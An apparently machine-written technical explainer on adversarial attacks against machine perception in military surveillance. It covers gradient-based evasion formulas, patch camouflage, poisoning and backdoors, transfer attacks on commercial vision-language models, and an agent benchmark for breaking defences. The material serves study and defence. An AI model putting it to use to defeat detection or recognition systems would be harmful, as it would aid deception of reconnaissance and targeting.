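# Attacks on machine perception in military surveillance, reconnaissance and biometric identification

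## Where surveillance and reconnaissance missions use machine perception

Machine perception is software that identifies what is in a sensor's output, such as a photograph, a radar image or a recording of speech. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it mainly for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the work of collecting and interpreting information about an opponent. Different models mark trucks in satellite images, match faces against watchlists, identify speakers on intercepted calls and sort captured documents by subject. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn their task from large numbers of examples rather than from rules written by a programmer.

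Militaries use machine perception in these missions mainly because there is more imagery than analysts can look through. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

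Opponents have always tried to hide from reconnaissance or mislead it. Neural networks give them another way to do this, because a network can fail on an image that a person would recognize easily. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, cites a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern led a vision model to label it a rifle. Whether such a trick matters to a military mission depends on where in the mission the model is used and what happens to its output.

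### From sensor to decision

Suppose a missile launcher stands at the edge of a wood and a reconnaissance aircraft passes over it. The aircraft's camera records reflected light and produces electro-optical imagery, which a computer processes as a grid of numbers. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines many radar echoes into another image, by day or night and through cloud, and a signals receiver picks up the crew's radio. The crew can change what these sensors record without access to a computer. They can cover or repaint the vehicle, park a dummy beside it, fix a printed pattern to its roof, or change what its radio transmits.

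The image then goes to an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class label and a confidence score. Software discards boxes that score below a chosen cut-off, so an opponent can keep the launcher out of the output by lowering its score enough, without making it resemble something else. The equivalent component for faces, fingerprints and voices is a recogniser, which compares a new sample with stored ones and returns the closest matches. An opponent can affect either component by changing the scene or, much earlier, by tampering with its training examples.

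With video or repeated images of one place, a tracker links successive detections into a path. The output is the history of one vehicle, including when it left the wood and where it stopped. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) names this kind of monitoring as one of two proven uses of computer vision in intelligence, along with change detection, which compares a place with its known baseline. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery and maps. A tracker can usually bridge a missed frame or two, but a longer gap, caused by a tunnel or a failing detector, may leave two short tracks that look like two vehicles.

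Sensor fusion combines the outputs of several sensors into one judgement. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, camera, radar and signals channels each send detections to a fusion system, which assesses whether the target is really there. An opponent who defeats the camera may still have to defeat the radar. Fusion can also add sources that an opponent can feed false data into directly. In the South China Sea, according to Pierson, China combines satellite imagery and coastal sensors with AIS, the system through which ships broadcast their identity and position. A crew can broadcast a false identity or position. The American system Maven can take in phone locations and social media posts, according to the newsletter article *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

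An analyst receives the result, typically as a marked box on a picture or map, and confirms or rejects it. The analyst may catch a false alarm, though checking it takes time. If every channel misses a launcher, no box appears and no analyst checks for it. Zhang and colleagues based their scenario on this difference. In it, people can examine only a small share of the feeds, so they review what the software has flagged. Enough decoys could occupy all the reviewers, until the force has to ignore the system.

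A commander then decides whether to act, a firing unit strikes the target, and analysts examine new imagery for damage. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this sequence in the US Army. The damage check relies on the same kinds of sensor as the original detection, so a convincing decoy can cause errors in both.

An intruder in the computer network can attack in other ways, such as by altering pixels on their way from sensor to model. Zhang and colleagues set these attacks aside, partly because someone already inside the network could launch more destructive ones. By contrast, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) examines the learned model, its data, the software, the run-time environment and the hardware as separate places to attack. It argues that cyber attacks on them are often more practical than mathematically computed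 inputs, provided the attacker has access. The two positions are compatible, since they disagree about how likely that access is. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, treats strong cyber defence as the first line of protection against many, probably most, attacks on AI components.

### Maven Smart System

Project Maven is the best-documented programme of this kind. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work started it on 26 April 2017 with a Department of Defense memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. He gave the team the narrow first task of providing software to detect and classify objects in drone video, and to raise alerts, for the campaign against Islamic State. The team started with 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven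 to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* (2017). Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon.

CSIS distinguishes between two things now called Maven: the programme, which includes the computer-vision models that recognise targets, and Maven Smart System (MSS), a software platform that displays the output of those models alongside many other feeds. Palantir builds MSS. Google, an early partner in the programme, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. NGA took over the imagery side in January 2023. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a program of record by the end of September, which means long-term funding, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters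 report published by Newsmax.

US Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data relevant to a targeting decision include drone video, SAR, ground-based radar, signals intelligence and documents. NGA's models detect and identify objects in the imagery and video and pass the detections to other military platforms, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The MSS screen shows potential targets in yellow boxes and outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike a target.

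People check the labels, select a target, compare the options by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects. Palantir says humans remain responsible for choosing and approving targets.

In exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using the platform matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war, Probasco reports. The platform also gives commanders new satellite images within minutes instead of hours, with detections already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

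The 2026 war in Iran was the first very large test of MSS. In the first 24 hours, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says is ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September.

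These counts of strikes and user accounts don't measure how many machine detections were correct, or how many targets came from a vision model rather than from lists that planners already had. The number of users also doesn't reliably show how much people rely on the models, because they also use MSS for logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Pierson, whose information runs to early January 2026, before the war, found that US agencies still did most imagery analysis by hand and treated model output as advice. She was arguing for faster adoption, and the war has probably made part of her description out of date.

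### Other countries, and other kinds of data

Pierson, relying on open-source reporting, describes differences in how China and Israel apply computer vision to imagery. Chinese forces use it across many units and missions, including continuous tracking of ships and construction in contested waters. Israeli forces tie it closely to targeting. Their software flags movement near a known site, and analysts validate the results.

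Ukraine's defence ministry began using the face search engine of the American company Clearview AI in March 2022, according to the company. An officer submits a photograph, the software compares it with images collected from the internet, and the officer checks the candidate matches. The person photographed can interfere with the search by changing his appearance, and someone who can place false pictures online could get them into the stored images.

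Audio systems usually turn speech into a transcript that text systems then process, so mistakes in the transcript carry over into each later step. In 2022, the American company Primer said that it had adapted its software to transcribe and translate intercepted Russian radio traffic from the war in Ukraine and identify the militarily useful passages. Because the input is the opponent's own speech, the opponent can stage a conversation for the system to intercept.

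The text tools in MSS are large language models, which are general-purpose models trained on very large collections of text. Users can upload documents and ask the model about them. According to CSIS, a former Maven technology chief at NGA said that such models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. A false detection can therefore end up in a written assessment, separated from the image that would reveal the error. The uploaded documents may also include text that an opponent wrote.

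### Counting right and wrong detections

Classification assigns one label to a whole image or a cut-out from it. Detection is harder because the model must also find each object and draw a box around it. A box normally counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. A common rule is that the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the total area they cover.

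Take an invented image that contains four trucks. The detector returns five boxes, here in order of confidence:

| Confidence | Truck there? | Correct so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| 0.90 | yes | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 0.70 | no | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 0.60 | yes | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 0.40 | no | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Three boxes are correct. The two boxes without a truck are false positives, and the fourth truck, which has no box, is a false negative. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct (3 of 5, or 60%), and recall is the share of real trucks found (3 of 4, or 75%). The operator can trade one against the other by changing the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.8 would remove both false positives but leave two trucks undetected instead of one.

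Mean average precision (mAP) sums up performance over all cut-offs. Each truck the detector found scores the precision at the row where it was found, and the truck it missed scores zero. The average of these scores (100%, 100%, 75% and 0%) is 69%, which is the average precision for trucks. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes. If the same detector scored 45% on launchers, its mAP over the two classes would be 57%. Some test sets repeat the calculation with stricter overlap rules, so scores from different tests are hard to compare.

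A high mean average precision (mAP) is weak evidence that a detector is safe from attack. The score averages performance over images the tester chose, whereas an opponent needs the detector to miss only one vehicle on one day, and that miss would barely lower the score.

### Three causes of failure

A detector may miss a launcher because conditions differ from those in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, and it can occur without an opponent. Probasco recounts that soldiers working with MSS noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that developers then improved it for a wider range of conditions. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) advise analysts to learn the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate its errors.

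Deception that would also fool a person is much older than machine learning. A net over a launcher hides it from both the human analyst and the detection model, and a good decoy looks real to both. Retraining the model on more images does not recover details the camera never recorded, but a different sensor or a view from another angle may capture them.

An attack aimed at the model exploits the way a particular network turns pixels into scores. The usual physical form is an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to make a vision model fail. A person looking at the same image would see a launcher with an odd pattern on it, so human review is a remedy if the image reaches a human. According to Zhang and colleagues, once defenders have noticed such an attack, it is often trivial to update the model against that specific example. They concluded that computed attacks meant to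 hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies, because attackers need considerable knowledge and often have cheaper and more effective methods available. This 2022 conclusion does not cover decoys and other false positives, which they left for later work.

The causes of missed detections overlap in the field. Pierson notes that opponents modify their equipment and that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly go out of date. A new paint scheme may be ordinary maintenance, camouflage against human eyes, or an attempt to make the vehicle look different from the training images. The defender often cannot tell which it is from a single missed detection.

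### Attacks during use and attacks during training

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) updates the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard vocabulary for attacks on AI. Two of its categories, evasion and poisoning, recur throughout the military literature. Baker Botts' *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a law firm's summary of the earlier edition, describes an evasion attack as one that alters the input to a deployed system to change its response, and a poisoning attack as one that adds corrupted data during training. The patch on the launcher's roof is an evasion attack, while mislabelling launchers in the training images would be poisoning. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

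Evasion requires control of the scene, which an armed force has over its own vehicles. It also has to work again on every pass, whatever the sensor's height and angle. Poisoning requires access to the model's training months or years earlier, but it then affects every place that uses the model.

That access might lie somewhere in Maven's supply chain. In 2017 government analysts cleaned the data and a commercial company provided labelling services. NGA has since planned a labelling effort worth more than $700 million, and Probasco counts at least 21 private companies that helped develop MSS for the 18th Airborne Corps. Pierson wants engineers to retrain models continuously so that the models keep up with an opponent's changes. Frequent retraining would shorten the useful life of any one patch, but it would also give corrupted data more chances to enter.

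## How an adversarial input is computed, and what the attacker needs to know

An evasion attack on a neural network uses much the same calculation as training. The network turns pixels into scores by passing them through layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software measures how wrong each answer is (the loss) and calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The list of these results is the gradient. Training then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates the gradient for the pixels instead, which shows which ones to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss.

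### Small changes that add up

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds the results. In a hypothetical example, the model takes 10,000 pixels as input and reports a launcher if the total is above zero. Its weights, some positive and some negative, have an average absolute value of 0.01, and an image of a launcher scores 1.5. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image.

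The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one, so every change lowers the score. Together the changes can lower it by up to 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0, from 1.5 to −0.5, and the detector then no longer reports the launcher. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.02.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this reasoning to explain why networks fail on images that look unchanged to a person. The more pixels an image has, the more small changes the attacker can add together. Their fast gradient sign method applies the idea to a full network:

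x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each of its values is positive or negative. Each pixel changes by ε, the maximum allowed. If the loss is linear near the image, no other change within that limit raises it more. The method needs only one gradient calculation. It made one network misclassify 87% of the altered images from CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes.

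Real networks are not linear, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output bends more along the attack direction than along a random one, which contradicts a purely linear explanation. The single step often works anyway, but an attacker can do better by taking several short steps and recalculating the gradient after each.

This iterated form is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test:

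xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack, and its accuracy was 56.1% against a single step and 45.8% against 20 steps. They also started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs reached very similar losses, so they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely find an input with a much higher loss.

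### Averaging over viewpoints and lighting

Both formulas compute a change to one fixed image. A pattern on a launcher's roof reaches the model through a camera whose distance and angle vary, in changing light, and a change computed for one view often stops working in the next. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising over many views at once, a method they named expectation over transformation:

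maximise over x′: E[ log P(c | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

In this formula, t is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation, a change of lighting or a complete 3D rendering of the object, and E is the average over all of them. P is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, c. The second term penalises visible difference, d, with a weight of λ. At each step the software draws a new sample of views and follows their average gradient. Because the pattern has to succeed on average across views, it cannot depend on details that disappear when the camera moves.

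The printed turtle mentioned earlier came from this experiment. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the model labelled it a rifle in 82%, gave another wrong label in 16% and recognised a turtle in 2%. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso, as intended, in 59%. Athalye and colleagues also had to model camera noise and the printer's colour errors. They found that covering a wider range of conditions generally takes a larger change to the object, so a pattern designed to work from every viewpoint is likely to be more conspicuous.

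### RAND's experiment on attacker knowledge

All three methods need the gradient of a model, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights. An armed force will rarely have the weights of its opponent's model. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this missing information matters.

In the RAND study's scenario, US forces use cameras, radar and signals receivers to search for a hidden high-value asset. The study covered only attempts to hide the asset, because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. It also includes a drone trial, a radar simulation and tests on voice recordings, but the experiment on attacker knowledge used CIFAR-10 photographs.

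The defender's model classified 73% of clean images correctly. The attacker used the fast gradient sign method at each of five levels of knowledge. When the attacker lacked the model's weights, it trained a substitute model and computed the attack on the substitute.

| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy (points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and network design | 65 | 8% |
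| Training data and network design | 63 | 10% |
| Network design only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so even the least informed attacker left the model little better than chance. Complete secrecy raised the model's accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. Blurring the attacker's training images as well, to imitate a different sensor, raised accuracy from 18% to 20%.

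Zhang and colleagues still advise the Department of Defense to protect its model weights and training data, because an attacker without them has to collect and label images and train its own model. They acknowledge in a note that knowing such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in their test. An attacker can also guess some details. In 2022, anyone who knew that an image-recognition system existed could have guessed that it used a convolutional network, the usual design for images at the time.

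The small model and dataset limit what these figures show about military systems. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels and show one object each. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the images are so alike that the attacker could train a near copy of the defender's model without having its data. An opponent of the United States would need overhead images of the right vehicles, taken by a similar sensor, and lacking them might reduce the attack's success much more than it did in the test. The attacker in the test could also alter every pixel digitally, which no printed pattern can do. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because it trained quickly, and their report gives it 64 hidden layers in the main text but three layers in a note. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy alone may not protect a model, but its percentages do not predict success against a fielded one. Zhang and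 colleagues recommend that the department repeat the test on its production models.

### Transfer to models the attacker has never seen

The black-box attack worked because a change computed on the substitute also fooled the target, an effect called transfer. Two networks that learn the same task from similar images often end up with similar gradients, so a change that fools one tends to fool the other. Mądry and colleagues found that the gradients were less similar, and attacks transferred less well, when the networks were larger or had trained against stronger attacks.

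The choice of substitute model can greatly affect how well an attack works. The attack-resistant network in their study scored 87.3% on clean images. A seven-step attack computed on the network itself reduced this to 50.0%. The same attack reduced it to 64.2% when computed on a separately trained resistant copy, and only to 86.0% when computed on an ordinary copy. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that attacks computed on resistant models also transfer better to other models. A laboratory that publishes a resistant model may therefore be giving attackers a better substitute.

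When an attacker can't inspect a model, making it give one particular wrong answer is harder than making it give any wrong answer. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) nevertheless did this to closed commercial vision-language models, which take an image and respond in text. They paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target images, then altered each photograph by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel until five openly available models represented it much as they represented its target. They then asked the commercial models to describe the altered photograph. They counted an attack as a success if another language model, GPT-4o, judged the description similar enough to a description of the target image.

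In August 2026 the method's success rate was 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. On six slightly older commercial models it averaged 75%, while M-Attack, an earlier method published in 2025, averaged 35%. Part of the gain came from varying brightness and colour balance during the calculation, much as Athalye and colleagues had varied lighting. Without that variation, success in a smaller test fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

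These attacks alter digital files, where the attacker controls every pixel, so they provide little evidence about whether a painted roof would work. They do weaken the argument that an opponent needs inside knowledge, because they were computed without the target models' weights or answers. A military model built on a public image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers, could share the weakness, though Jia and colleagues did not test one. An attacker may not need to see the image in advance. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports strong transfer to commercial models for universal changes, which an attacker computes once and applies to many images.

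### What defences cost

Zhang and colleagues tried two inexpensive defences. With shelved models, the defender splits its training data, trains a separate model on each part and deploys one of them. If an opponent steals the weights, the defender switches to another model, and the white-box attack becomes a black-box one. But each model is weaker because it is trained on less data. Under the black-box attack, three models, each trained on a third of the data, kept 10–12% accuracy, while a single model trained on all of it kept 18%. The full model kept 8% under the white-box attack, so even after a theft, switching to a shelved model would gain only two to four percentage points.

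Their other defence scrambled the pixels of each image before the model received it, in a way that would be difficult for an attacker to copy. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. It also reduced accuracy by 20 percent, because convolutional networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels and scrambling breaks these up. The protection depends on keeping the scrambling secret, because an attacker who learned it could include it in the gradient calculation.

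Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between the two sides:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker looks for the permitted change δ that does the most damage, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. In practice the software attacks each training image and trains the network on the result. With seven attack steps per image, this takes roughly eight gradient calculations where ordinary training takes one. The method also needs a larger network. Small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against strong attacks gave every image the same label.

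In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", adversarial training lowered even the large network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 87.3%, more than doubling its error rate. A reconnaissance system with the same loss would make more errors whether or not anyone was attacking it. The training raised accuracy under the strongest attack tested to 45.8%.

Later work has narrowed both gaps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack, but used 500 million training samples. The model still misclassified about one in four attacked images on a very simple task. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes that such studies in computer vision conclude that scale alone isn't a full solution.

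Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). A model that resists faint changes across a whole image may still fail when a patch changes a small area completely. The same paper discusses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and can prove that no change below a certain size would alter the answer. Changes larger than that size can typically still be too faint for people to notice, and the method is slow because it runs the model many times per image.

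### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that this number depends heavily on how the tester sets up the attack. Gradient masking is a common cause of false confidence. It occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to a standard attack without removing the model's underlying weakness. An attacker who knows about the defence can work around it, for example by computing the attack on a substitute model.

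*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts repeated failures of proposed defences. Attackers who adapted to the defence got past ten detection methods in early work, then seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Researchers later broke all thirteen defences they examined from 2018 to 2020. Many models that had seemed reliable also scored lower on AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks that became a stricter common test.

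Fixed tests also miss some weaknesses. Some newer defences add dummy classes, which are extra labels meant to absorb attacked images. AutoAttack counts pushing an image into a dummy class as a success, even though this does not harm the defender. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that such tests therefore severely overestimate how robust these defences are, and that measuring their robustness requires an attack designed for dummy classes.

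The same caution applies to filters that clean an image before it reaches the model. Jia and colleagues tried six, including JPEG compression and a learned cleaning network. On average the filters cut the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 68.8%, and the best one left it at 58.7%. The attack was apparently not tuned to any of the filters, so an attacker who knew which one was in use could probably do better.

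Tailoring an attack to a defence has usually required an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether an AI agent could do this. Its strongest agent broke 18 of 24 defences written in the style of homework exercises, but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code. Coding agents have improved considerably since March 2025, so the result on research code probably understates what they can do now.

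## Printed patterns against detectors in aerial and satellite imagery

The attacks on commercial models described above altered digital files. A launcher's crew would have to print or paint the pattern, and patterns that work almost perfectly when added to an image digitally often lose much of their effect outdoors.

### What happens between the computer and the camera

Printing causes the first loss. A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and it blurs abrupt changes between neighbouring dots. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, allowed for both when they computed patches to hide real cars:

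minimise over P: max(S) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

P is the patch, and S is the set of objectness scores, which measure the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. NPS, the non-printability score, rises as the patch's colours move further from those a printer can produce. TV, the total variation, rises with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours smooth patterns.

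Too much smoothing weakens the attack. In digital tests for *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied the weight on total variation (TV), the smoothing penalty. Their patch lowered objectness scores by 33% with no smoothing, 81% with a weight of 1 and 47% with a weight of 40. Military paint and cloth also restrict the design. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), many published patterns rely on colours that are difficult to make with real pigments and textiles.

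Distance is usually a bigger problem. In the sharpest commercial satellite images, each pixel covers a square of ground about 0.3 metres wide, so a patch 1 metre square covers about 11 pixels. The roof patch that Du and colleagues printed had the same area, but its digital design contained 32,000 pixels. A satellite would average about 2,900 of these into each pixel it recorded, leaving a few blocks of blended colour.

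A flat patch on a roof also appears foreshortened to a camera looking from the side, and at 60 degrees from the vertical it appears half as long. Sun and shade change its colours. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 14 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which smears small details. Video compression then discards some of the remaining detail. An attacker can prepare for these changes by averaging over many simulated views when designing the pattern, as Athalye and colleagues did with the turtle. Du and colleagues simulated printing errors, changes in brightness and contrast, and rotations of up to 20 degrees. This can't help if the camera records too few pixels to show the pattern.

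### RAND's trial with a Jeep

Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches outdoors as part of the RAND study. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open high desert. A professional drone photographer filmed the Jeep from heights of 0 to 400 feet (about 120 metres) at 1,080-pixel resolution. Some runs had no patches, some had patches on the Jeep, and others had patches on the ground along its route.

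The trial used three Faster R-CNN detectors, each trained on different images. Two were trained on xView and Cars Overhead With Context, which are public collections of overhead images of towns and their surroundings, and the third on RAND's own drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. The attacker had complete knowledge of all three detectors. Zhang and colleagues restricted the patches to printable colours and designed one patch to work at a range of sizes.

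Pasting the patches into images from the detectors' own datasets cut detection rates to nearly zero for all three models. Outdoors, the printed patches interfered with detection only up to a drone height of about 100 feet (30 metres), above which the camera could no longer record the patterns clearly. Even at 100 feet, the published examples show detectors splitting the Jeep into two objects instead of missing it, so an analyst would still have received boxes to check.

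The trial has several weaknesses as a test of what patches can do. None of the detectors had a class for Jeeps, and two were not designed for desert scenes. The xView model often labelled the Jeep a building, although all three models located it in most frames without a patch. The digital and outdoor tests also used different scenes, so printing and distance may not account for the whole gap in results. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for the printed patches at any height.

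They concluded that an opponent would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields to hide something at the distances at which real reconnaissance systems operate. That would limit the method to targets that rarely move. However, the patch size needed depends on how much ground each pixel covers, and a longer lens can offset a greater distance.

By a rough calculation, the football-field estimate looks too large for the sharpest satellites. If the drone's video was 1,920 pixels wide and showed a strip of ground 1.5 times as wide as the drone's height, each pixel would cover about 2.4 centimetres at 100 feet, and a 1-metre patch would be 42 pixels wide. To fill as many pixels in a satellite image with 0.3-metre pixels, a patch would have to be about 13 metres wide, which is still far too wide for the roof of a vehicle.

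Zhang and colleagues also suggest a defence based on size. The defender can run detection on enlarged and shrunken copies of each image, or use separate models for targets at different scales, and then combine the results. A patch that works at one size is very unlikely to work at all of them. This defence requires extra computing for every image.

### How often a hidden vehicle would reappear

Zhang and colleagues add that a patch on a moving vehicle would not be enough even if it worked in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers only 46 metres in that time, so a good tracker could follow it.

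The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on errors in different frames being uncorrelated, an assumption noted in the report. Successive frames show almost the same view, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. In a simple model, the detector gives the same result for a run of n frames, and each new run has a 1% chance of being a detection. The average time between sightings is then 100 × n ÷ 30 seconds.

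| Frames in each run | Average time between sightings | Chance of staying hidden for a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | 1 in 70 million |
| 10 | 33 seconds | 16% |
| 30 | 100 seconds | 55% |
| 300 | 17 minutes | 94% |

The detector finds the vehicle in 1% of frames in every row, but the gaps between sightings are longer when those frames come in longer runs. With runs of 30 frames, the vehicle could travel 1.4 kilometres between sightings.

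Correlation also helps the defender in one way, because each sighting lasts longer. Many trackers start a path only after several successive detections, to avoid following false alarms. If errors were independent, two detections in a row would occur only about once every five and a half minutes. A run of 30 detections would be much more convincing than isolated ones.

How long the runs last depends on how quickly the view changes. A circling drone or a turning vehicle would shorten them, while a steady view from a distance could make them very long. Results from Du and colleagues suggest that some influences on how well a patch works last for a whole video, since their patches lowered one car's average score by 79% and another's by 25% in the same car park. RAND's 3.3 seconds is therefore best read as the shortest plausible interval for a patch that works in 99% of frames. It doesn't apply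 to a satellite that takes one picture per pass, where such a patch would hide the vehicle on 99 passes out of 100.

### Patches on aircraft and cars

Aircraft have room for larger patterns than cars do. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), a Dutch study whose authors include defence ministry staff, tested patches on aircraft. The researchers took images from DOTA, a public collection of satellite and Google Earth images, divided them into squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and pasted patches onto the aircraft. The target was YOLOv2, an early version of a widely used family of fast detectors.

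Their large patch had a fifth of the width and height of the box around the aircraft, so it covered 4% of the box. It reduced average precision to 5.6%, with the detector's results on unaltered images taken as 100%. A patch of random noise of the same size reduced it to 52.3%, so much of the effect came from covering part of the aircraft. The small patch, half as wide and half as tall as the large one, gives better evidence that the computed pattern itself has an effect. Average precision was 37.8% with that patch and 94.0% with a noise patch of the same size.

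More practical versions of the patch reduced detection less. With the large patch beside the aircraft, average precision was still 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for noise, and a small patch in muted colours was also much less effective. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank the large patch to the smaller size, its advantage over noise fell from 47 percentage points to 24. This supports RAND's argument that patches are sensitive to scale.

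On an airliner 40 metres long, the large patch would be about 8 metres wide, or 27 pixels in an image with 0.3 metres per pixel. A satellite might therefore record enough of the pattern for the patch to work, but Adhikari and colleagues had not tested a printed patch on a real aircraft.

Du and colleagues tested printed patches on cars from greater heights than the one at which RAND's patches stopped working. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Their detector was YOLOv3, trained further on overhead images of cars, and the attacker knew everything about it. One design was a 1,189 by 841 millimetre sheet of coated paper on the car's roof. The other was three paper strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around the car.

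The average objectness score fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch. These percentages measure the drop in the score, not the share of frames in which the patch hid the car. If a car starts with a score of 0.9, an 80% reduction leaves 0.18, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5. A 25% reduction leaves 0.675, and the detector still reports the car.

The outdoor test compared patched cars with bare ones, but not with cars carrying printed sheets of random noise. In the digital version of the car park test, random patterns lowered scores by 51%, more than the computed patches did on two of the three real cars there. The sample was also small. Du and colleagues collected 4,699 frames of patched cars on the side street, which is about three minutes of video at 25 frames a second. Their results show that a printed patch can defeat a detector from 40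 metres or more, but don't give a reliable estimate of how often it would.

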